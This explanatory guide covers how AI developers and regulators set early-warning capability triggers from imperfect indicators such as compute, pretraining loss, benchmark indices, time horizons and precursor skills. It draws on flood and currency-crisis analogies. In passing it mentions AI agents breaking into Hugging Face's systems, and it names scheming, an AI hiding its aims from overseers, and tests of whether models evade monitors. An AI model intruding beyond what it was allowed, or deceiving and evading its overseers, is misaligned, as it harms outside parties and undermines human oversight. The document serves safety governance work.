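# How to set early-warning triggers for AI capabilities from imperfect leading indicators

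## What an early-warning trigger is and how it can fail

An early-warning trigger is a level of some measured quantity at which people start a response they agreed on beforehand. Flood authorities set triggers on river gauge readings, and banking supervisors set them on credit figures. Since 2023, AI developers have set them on their models' abilities, because some abilities could help a user build a weapon or break into a power grid, and the protections take time to build. In each case, the aim is to have the protection ready before the danger arrives, without bearing its full burden during the long periods when there is no danger.

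### The parts of a trigger

A town on a river might have a water gauge some way upstream. The height of the water at the gauge is the leading indicator, a measurement that tends to change before the event of concern happens. Four metres is the cut-off, the value at which someone gives a warning. The response is to put up flood barriers, which takes crews six hours, and someone, such as the duty engineer, has the authority to send them out. The cut-off becomes a trigger only once the town has tied it to a response and settled who gives the order, so that nobody has to argue about the barriers while the water is rising.

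OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, went through the same steps in August 2026 with an unreleased model called Astra. It had already put the cut-off, the response, and the division of authority in writing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also at that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what to do, top management approves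 or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

Over a few days in early August, internal tests showed a large advance in Astra's coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

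In further testing, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that had not been disclosed. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that the model met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra two days later with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

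OpenAI acted on a doubt more than three weeks before it had a settled finding, as an early-warning trigger should lead a developer to do. But its response looks narrower than the one in the framework, which calls for a halt to further development. OpenAI reported delays to parts of Astra's development and release. (It also stopped some training for two weeks, but it ties that stop to a separate incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.) The delays may be consistent with the framework, since the halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards. But in that case the length of the halt depended on OpenAI's own judgement of when it had specified them, which is hard for an outsider to check.

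### Four outcomes

The river town can end up in four situations, depending on whether a usable warning comes and whether the event happens.

| | The flood comes | No flood would have come |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning in time** | Hit: the barriers are up when the water arrives | False alarm: the crews lose a night's sleep for nothing |
| **No warning, or one too late to use** | Missed warning: the water finds the streets open | Correct silence: everyone sleeps |

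Late warnings belong in the bottom row. Suppose high water usually takes nine hours to travel from the gauge to the town, and the crews need six hours to put up the barriers. One spring the water arrives in five hours, when the barriers are still an hour from finished. The gauge passed four metres before the flood, so a tally that counted only whether a warning came first would record a success. People may have had time to carry their carpets upstairs, but the warning was a miss for the response the town had planned. The same indicator with the same cut-off can therefore be adequate for a fast response and useless for a slow one.

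OpenAI's framework, for example, gives two alternative signs for the Critical level of self-improvement, one labeled "leading" and the other "lagging". The lagging sign is a full model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anyone who waits for that sign learns of the acceleration months after it began. OpenAI addresses this delay by saying that slow investments in safety and security should already be well advanced by the time a model reaches the lower High level.

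*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two causes of false alarms. Either the threshold was set too low, or an estimate was wrongly above a sound threshold. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem, but if it is set too high, some real dangers won't trigger an alarm.

Sometimes it is also impossible to tell afterwards which box a case belongs in. A flood leaves a high-water mark on the barriers, so the town can tell a hit from a false alarm the next morning. But if nobody ever uses Astra in a severe attack, that could be because the safeguards worked or because nobody would have managed such an attack even without them.

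### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The cut-offs in OpenAI's framework are capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets such a threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

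Such a threshold can serve as a warning because ability comes before harm. Even when a model could help with a weapon, an attack still requires someone who wants to carry it out, access to the model, materials, and a way past society's defences. A developer can test for the ability before any of these are in place. It can also repeat the test on every new model, whereas catastrophic attacks are too rare to count. Early warning also matters because safeguards are slow to build. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, supports setting thresholds before development starts, partly because protections against biological, chemical and advanced cyber risks may need considerable resources and lead time before a model can be released.

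A risk threshold limits harm directly, by capping the probability of harm of a given size. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. An AI risk threshold might require that releasing a model raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by no more than a set number of percentage points.

Koessler and colleagues give several arguments for limits of this kind, mainly that harm is what society cares about. Capabilities are only a proxy for harm, and a developer can choose the wrong ones. Harm can also be measured in common units. A company might set its capability thresholds for hacking and persuasion at very different levels of danger without noticing, but it can compare expected deaths or financial losses directly. They concede that it could make this comparison with risk estimates alone.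 Finally, a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

Risk is hard to estimate because there is little data from past incidents, and the events that matter most are rare and extreme. The relevant information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that can no longer argue about the limit still has a reason to underestimate the risk. Even regulators with long experience disagree on what the limit should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues found across industries and countries range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year.

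They propose using the risk threshold to set the capability threshold. The steps are to set an acceptable level of risk, map the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. As a hypothetical example, suppose the limit is one successful biological attack per century and ten groups a year make an attempt. Each attempt can then have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so the capability threshold should be the level of ability at which a model's help would raise a group's chances to that figure. If a hundred groups a year actually make an attempt, the same threshold allows an average of one successful attack per decade, and testing the model would not reveal the mistake.

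Given these uncertainties, Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions and let risk estimates inform them. They also criticize companies for mostly asking whether an ability could lead to catastrophe and not how probable that is, which can make thresholds too strict. This 2024 advice still fits what developers do, although Anthropic has since moved some way towards judging risk directly by requiring, in its current policy, published reports on the overall level of risk from its models.

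A compute threshold, a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an even less direct indicator of harm. Developers can forecast training compute early, which makes the threshold convenient for lawmakers. But better algorithms keep making smaller models more capable, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that such a limit can miss dangerous small models while overburdening evaluators with harmless large ones. The Forum recommends using compute as a first filter at most, as do Koessler and colleagues.

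### How triggers entered AI policy

Anthropic adopted the first version of its policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version defined capability levels, set the protections required at each, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.

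By then the general form was becoming known as an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, describes promises that a model that can do X must have protections Y around it. A few months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky pointed out that companies had not explained how they chose the thresholds in the frameworks published so far. He did not blame them much, since thorough research might have taken years while the models kept improving. But as he says, the first AI triggers were therefore educated guesses.

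The idea then spread quickly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The first common element it describes is capability thresholds.

Not all the commitments behind the thresholds have lasted. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to meet the stricter, industry-wide standard alone, though it has made some commitments that apply if competitors do the same. The thresholds remain, but part of the response to crossing them now depends on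 other companies.

As of late 2026, the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for novel ones, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which the company has since declared the automated research threshold met. OpenAI applied its 2025 thresholds to Astra but is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

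Legislators have borrowed from the companies' frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The EU act also sets a compute threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk and its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

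### The decisions in order

A company or government that sets a trigger has to make roughly the following decisions, and a mistake in an early one is hard to correct in the later ones.

1. Which event is worth a trigger, and what is the response? Karnofsky looks for threats with a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, where the protections are hard to put in place. If they are easy, a developer can just put them in place now.
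2. Who takes the reading, and who can order the response? Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, face the same choice in deciding who should sort AI systems into levels of access. Developers are fast but nobody independent checks them, and regulators have authority but are slow and coarse. They favour an independent body.
3. Which indicator changes early enough, and for the right reasons?
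4. How often has that indicator been right, counting the quiet periods as well as the disasters?
5. Where does the cut-off go, given what a missed warning costs and what a false alarm costs?
6. Is the lead time longer than the response time, and by what safety margin?
7. What happens when a reading is uncertain, or when two indicators disagree?
8. How will people behave once they know where the trigger is, and will the indicator still mean the same thing afterwards?

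## Choosing the indicator to watch

An upstream gauge is a good flood indicator because water has to pass it before reaching the town. Nothing a developer can measure about an AI model is related so simply to a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so the developer has to choose among imperfect indicators. Five tests help with the choice.

- Whatever moves the indicator should also bring the danger closer. If the two have merely risen together in the past, they can part without notice.
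- The indicator should move before the danger arrives, and early enough for the planned response.
- People should be able to measure it cheaply and often. A gauge that someone reads once a year won't catch many floods.
- Two developers with equally dangerous models should get the same reading, or a regulator can't hold them to the same cut-off.
- The scale should not run out. A gauge three metres tall is no use for a cut-off of four.

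Developers, researchers and lawmakers have used or proposed at least six indicators of AI ability, and each does poorly on at least one of these tests.

### Training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the useful operations each chip performs per second, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second will perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Training compute is measured in the same unit at every company, and it is available earlier than any other indicator.

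According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, a run of that size would exceed the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 but fall short of the 10^26 that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to identify frontier models.

It is now doubtful that a threshold of 10^26 training operations picks out the right models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

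A fixed compute cut-off corresponds to a higher level of ability every year because algorithms keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates this improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train this year will need fewer than 2 × 10^25 next year. More compute still produces a more capable model, other things being equal.

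One remedy is to lower the cut-off. Anthropic has argued for 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, which reports remarks by co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that a rule based on 10^26 alone had not covered the Hugging Face break-in. He expects the lower cut-off to catch more of Anthropic's models than of its rivals' because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, but he can't check this because companies keep their training compute secret. If progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of it.

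### Pretraining loss

A language model begins its training by learning to predict text. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. The developer notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

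loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%. The test takes little compute compared with training. A developer can run it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results.

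In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on shared triggers, with common limits based on loss "and other measurements". OpenAI published his article together with loss figures for its own models since GPT-3.5. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be developing a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

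He bases his case on the abilities that appeared as loss fell. The middle column below shows his figures converted to the typical probability of the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Loss on OpenAI's test set | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
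| below 0.8 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities but doesn't know which |

OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732, so the last row may not be far off.

Pachocki admits that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. This is a serious weakness in using loss to set cut-offs, because OpenAI matched losses to abilities only once it had the models. A flood authority, by contrast, knows in advance which streets four metres of water will reach. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which ability would appear at which loss.

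But not knowing which abilities a fall in loss will bring is also a reason to watch loss. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, detect only the abilities that someone thought to test for. If each large fall in loss has brought something unexpected, a developer can treat the next fall as a reason to look harder for new abilities. Pachocki makes this argument when he warns that OpenAI may not be testing today for the abilities that come next.

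He lists four difficulties with using loss as a shared measure. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out advances made after pretraining, which have drastically raised ability. Nobody knows how low loss can go, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable.

Loss is hard to compare across companies because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same file equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities each model assigns to the tokens add up to 720. If one company splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800 longer ones, the first model has a loss of 0.72 per token and the second has a loss of 0.90. That difference is about as large as the one between GPT-4 and OpenAI's best unreleased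 model.

Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test set. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, which thezvi reports is directly comparable with OpenAI's results because both companies split text in the same way. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief suggests dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the test file, which is the same for everyone. The result still depends on which file is used. OpenAI tests on its own code, and Pachocki concedes that this is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026, measured on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable.

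The significance of a given fall in loss depends on the lowest possible loss, which is unknown. If that floor were 0.6 on OpenAI's test set, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error, but if it were 0.3, the same fall would remove only about a sixth. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so evenly spaced loss limits could allow unequal increases in danger.

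### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The obvious alternative is to wait until the model is finished and test what it can do, but any single benchmark soon becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

The method resembles the statistics behind school examinations. It assigns each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score on a benchmark is then:

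expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known results. Not every model has to take every test, as long as the sets of tests that different models take overlap enough to link the models.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 would score 27%, one at 140 would score 50%, and one at 150 would score 73%. Between abilities of 170 and 180, the score would rise only from 95% to 98%, so measuring progress in that range would require harder benchmarks.

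Epoch AI defined the scale's units arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, but in practice it can measure only as high as the available hard benchmarks allow. No particular score means that a model can help with a weapon, so a developer would have to find out separately which dangerous abilities tend to appear at 160 or 180, much as Pachocki did with loss.

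Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe AECI as combining internal and external benchmarks, so outsiders can't fully reproduce it. The index also somewhat favours Anthropic's models, because the company tests Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones. To compare companies with the index, a regulator would have to standardise both the benchmarks and the settings used to test each model.

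### Does loss track ability?

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in December 2026 in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. His main objection is that loss may not measure what the limit is supposed to control. The best evidence comes from four OpenAI models, for which 机器之心 gives these figures.

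| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on ability, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but ranks third of the four on ability.

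Suppose a regulator had set a limit on each indicator in late 2024. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let GPT-4o, o1 and o3 through. An AECI limit of 140 would have stopped o1 in December 2024 and o3 the following April, but never GPT-4.5. A compute limit would probably have given the same result as the loss limit, since GPT-4.5 was the larger model. No loss limit could have stopped o3 without also stopping GPT-4.5. Stopping o3 would have required a limit of at least 0.902, which is within 0.002 of stopping GPT-4o, the weakest of the four.

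Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, while their AECI scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. The result does not depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks. In the public index, Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06, close to Anthropic's figures.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 sets a base model's potential against a finished product's performance. GPT-4.5 did not go through the training that made o3 a reasoning model, and it might have overtaken o3 if it had. Loss may therefore be a fair measure of what a developer could later make out of a model, which is useful to know in advance. But a regulator also needs some idea of how much the later training will add, and for models with a loss near 0.90 it has added anywhere up to 22 points.

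The other reply comes from more recent data. 机器之心 gives both loss and AECI for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher AECI. But sorting the models by date would predict their AECI about as well, because nearly everything about them was improving at once. thezvi raises the same doubt about OpenAI's data. The rise in AECI for a given drop in loss also varies. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and AECI rose by 4.7 points, while from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, loss fell by 0.005 and AECI rose by only 2.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss at OpenAI has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, and the ECI has not sped up to match.

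Kaplan's summary, which Faisal quotes, is that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but not an upper one. If that is right, a developer whose model crosses a loss limit has good reason to act, but one whose model stays on the safe side has learned very little, because reinforcement learning can still turn a model like GPT-4o into one like o3. This is a severe limitation for an early-warning trigger, because developers need to be able to rely on it when it hasn't fired.

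The two scientists are closer than their headlines suggest. Pachocki named the blindness to later training himself, and asked for other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would add a measure of the finished model such as the ECI, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. They still disagree about whether a hard limit should rest on loss, and on this point the 2024 and 2025 models favour Kaplan. (His further objections, that developers could game a loss limit and that it might push them towards riskier training, concern how people react to a trigger.)

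### The time horizon

The time horizon is a separate check on this argument, in units that are easier to grasp. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out to describe AI capabilities in terms of human ones. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the model's success rate against the time people took. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

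Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, and 3 hours for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours. Yet thezvi finds little difference in OpenAI's pretraining loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A regulator who watched only loss would have seen almost no change in nearly three years, while the time horizon grew about ninetyfold.

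A longer time horizon plausibly makes a model more dangerous, because breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps, and a model that loses track of the task after ten minutes can't do it alone. But METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, as Lee points out, and much real work has none of these features. METR also measures the horizon mainly on software tasks, so it is more informative about hacking and automated research than about biology.

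The greater problem is the upper end of the scale. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest in the set. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours but could not establish a firm upper limit. Harder tasks would extend the scale, but timing people on a task that takes a working week means paying them for the week, so the expense doubles each time AI's horizon doubles.

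### The share of research done by AI

A developer can look inside its own laboratory for signs of the danger that AI will improve itself without human control. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's AI research and development that is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides up its compute. The share of research done by AI is about as direct an indicator of this danger as a developer can get. It has little to do with biological weapons, except that faster research would make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner.

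The meaning of a figure for the percentage of research done by AI depends on which research one counts. If AI writes nearly all of a company's code, people may still supply the ideas that matter. Pachocki argues that talk of AI replacing researchers usually overlooks the crucial search for better pretraining algorithms, where a few simple insights could bring sudden progress. He attributes OpenAI's rapid gains of 2026 mostly to older research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. A single percentage for all research could hide a change in how much AI contributes to such ideas.

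The scale also ends at 100%, and its most dangerous part is near the end. If AI does its share of the work instantly, the remaining human work limits the speed of research. Research can then go at most twice as fast with half of the work automated, ten times as fast with 90%, and a hundred times as fast with 99%. An error of a few points makes little difference in the middle of the scale but could make a large one near the top.

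Outsiders also find the figure very hard to check. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Comparing two companies would be harder still. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside assessors use such different threat models and scoring rules that comparisons across assessments can be meaningless.

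### Precursory capabilities

All the indicators so far measure something general, so the developer has to guess how it relates to a particular danger. A developer can also start from the danger and work backwards. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) define precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible. For example, a thief who can't find a vault or can't open it can't empty it, even with a good getaway driver. Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in a causal order leading to the dangerous ability, so that a developer can see how many steps remain.

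Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025) proposes using these skills as triggers in place of today's capability thresholds. People can reasonably disagree about whether a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, a phrase from OpenAI's first framework. A test for a narrower skill leaves less room for argument, and outsiders can check it more easily. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) says developers should also tell government AI safety institutes about such a skill as soon as they find it, before releasing the model, so that the institutes can warn one another.

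If loss gives a lower bound on ability, a missing precursor skill gives an upper bound, because a model that lacks a necessary skill can't perform the dangerous act, whatever its general score. But a model may have several of the necessary skills and still be far from combining them, so a trigger on an early precursor will produce many false alarms.

This works only if the skill is really necessary, which is often unclear in cases of misuse. A model that can't plan an attack may still be dangerous in the hands of someone who can. The model might also reach the goal in a way that the experts who drew up the list didn't think of. Tests for precursors are therefore safest to rely on for dangers in which the model acts alone, such as scheming, where an AI hides its real aims from its overseers. Pistillo and Stix used scheming as their example.

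Pistillo also considers the objection that nobody understands AI abilities well enough to draw up the list, and that these abilities change too fast for it to stay correct. An international standard typically takes about three years to develop. He answers that experts could begin with the parts they agree on, through a quicker body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and leave formal standards for later. That would help with the delay, but a list of five precursors gives early warning only if models acquire them one after another, with enough time in between. If one new model acquires the last three together, as may happen when general ability jumps, the developer learns about all three at once.

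### Limit evaluations

What Karnofsky calls a limit evaluation is the closest a developer can safely come to measuring the danger itself. It is the hardest test of a dangerous ability that a developer could in principle run and use for an important decision. For biological weapons, the model might guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A Frontier Model Forum technical report describes a similar test, in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures the model's contribution.

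Such a test doesn't require a theory of how loss or benchmark scores turn into danger, but it is slow and expensive. Anthropic had new internal models in August, September and November 2026, besides the ones it released, and it could hardly have recruited a new group of amateurs for each. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and often get only days. They also warn that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on what a system can do. If the amateurs fail a limit evaluation, their failure is strong evidence of safety only if they and the model made a serious attempt.

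A practical approach is to use cheap indicators to decide when to run the expensive full evaluation. Before training, the planned compute shows whether a model could be much larger than the last one. During pretraining, an unexpected fall in loss gives the developer a reason to start recruiting participants and booking laboratory space. After reinforcement learning, the ECI and the precursor tests show whether the finished model has improved enough to need the full evaluation. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary evaluation, which is far less disruptive than a halt to development, so the developer can set low cut-offs for the cheap indicators.

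The order matters because of models like o3. If low loss were the only way to qualify for the costly laboratory test, GPT-4.5 would have been tested and o3 would have been released without it. Low loss can be a reason to evaluate a model sooner, but no model should skip evaluation because its loss is high.

Karnofsky suggests designing the cheaper tests so that a model that fails one would almost certainly fail the limit evaluation too. For example, a model that can't answer an expert's questions about a laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide an amateur through it. This remains an assumption until a developer checks it by occasionally running the limit evaluation on models that failed the cheaper test and recording how often they pass.

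## Measuring how often an indicator is right

A developer can check any indicator by counting how often it gave a warning before past events and during quiet periods. There is no list of past AI catastrophes, so the method is easier to learn from banking and currency crises, which economists have used to score dozens of indicators.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Before counting anything, the scorer has to define the event and decide how long a warning stays valid. The river town might define a flood as water in at least one street, and count a warning as correct if a flood arrives between six hours and two days later. Crews need at least six hours to finish the barriers, and if the flood arrives more than two days after the high reading, the reading probably came from a different storm.

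Suppose the town has gauge records for 200 winter weeks, 10 of which had floods. It can try several cut-offs on those records.

| Cut-off | Floods with a warning (of 10) | Hit rate | Quiet weeks with a warning (of 190) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 5 | 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 4 metres | 8 | 80% | 19 | 10% |
| 3 metres | 10 | 100% | 76 | 40% |

To draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the town plots each cut-off as a point, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side, and joins the points. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the town never gives a warning, and ends in the top right, where it always does. A useless gauge would produce a diagonal line, because lowering the cut-off would raise both rates equally, while a perfect gauge's curve would pass through the top left corner, where every event is caught with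 no false alarms.

The area under the curve, or AUC, sums this up in one number. It is 0.5 for a useless indicator, 1 for a perfect one and about 0.93 for the town's gauge. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flood week had a higher reading than a randomly chosen quiet week. It therefore doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off, and economists can use it to compare indicators without first agreeing on how bad a false alarm is.

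But two indicators can have the same AUC and differ in ways that matter a great deal to the user. One might give a warning before 60% of events without a single false alarm, but do no better than chance on the remaining 40%. Another might reach a hit rate of 100% only at a false-alarm rate of 40%, with a curve that is a straight line up to that point. Both have an AUC of 0.8. A developer who has to halt training at every warning would much prefer the first, while one who only has to run an extra test might prefer the second. The AUC also doesn't reflect how early the warnings came or how common the event is, and it doesn't show which cut-off to use.

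### The signals method

After currency crises hit Europe in 1992, Mexico in 1994 and much of Asia in 1997, economists looked for signs that people could have noticed beforehand. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposes watching a set of monthly indicators and treating an extreme value of any of them as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), from the US Federal Reserve, repeats the exercise and explains the method in detail.

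The first step is to define a crisis. Edison combines the monthly fall in a country's currency with the fall in its foreign reserves, and counts a crisis when the combined measure is more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. The original study used a threshold of three standard deviations. Edison chose the lower threshold because it produced a list of crises closer to the original study's, which shows how much the definition depends on the researcher's judgment.

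The second step is to set a cut-off for each indicator. The cut-off is the same percentile in every country, such as the worst 10% of months in that country's history, so its actual value varies. A 25% loss of reserves counts as a signal in Thailand but not in Mexico, where reserves had often fallen further.

Finally, the scorer sorts every month by whether there was a signal and whether a crisis followed within 24 months, and computes

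noise-to-signal ratio = (share of quiet months with a signal) / (share of pre-crisis months with a signal)

If a country has 300 months of data and four crises whose 24-month windows don't overlap, 96 months are pre-crisis and 204 are quiet. An indicator that signals in 10 of the quiet months (5%) and 20 of the pre-crisis months (21%) has a ratio of 0.24, the first share divided by the second. A random signal would have a ratio of about 1. Kaminsky and colleagues chose the cut-off with the lowest ratio.

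This choice tends to produce strict cut-offs, because a cut-off that flags only a few very extreme readings can have an excellent ratio even if it misses most crises. Edison considered cut-offs that flagged between the most extreme 10% and 20% of months, and for most indicators the best was 10%, the strictest in that range.

The ratio also counts months rather than crises, which are what a government cares about. In Edison's larger sample of 28 countries, the real exchange rate (the price of a currency after allowing for inflation) had the best ratio of all the indicators, but came only 15th by the share of crises with at least one signal beforehand. It had a large number of good signals because it signalled month after month before several crises, but it didn't signal at all before many others.

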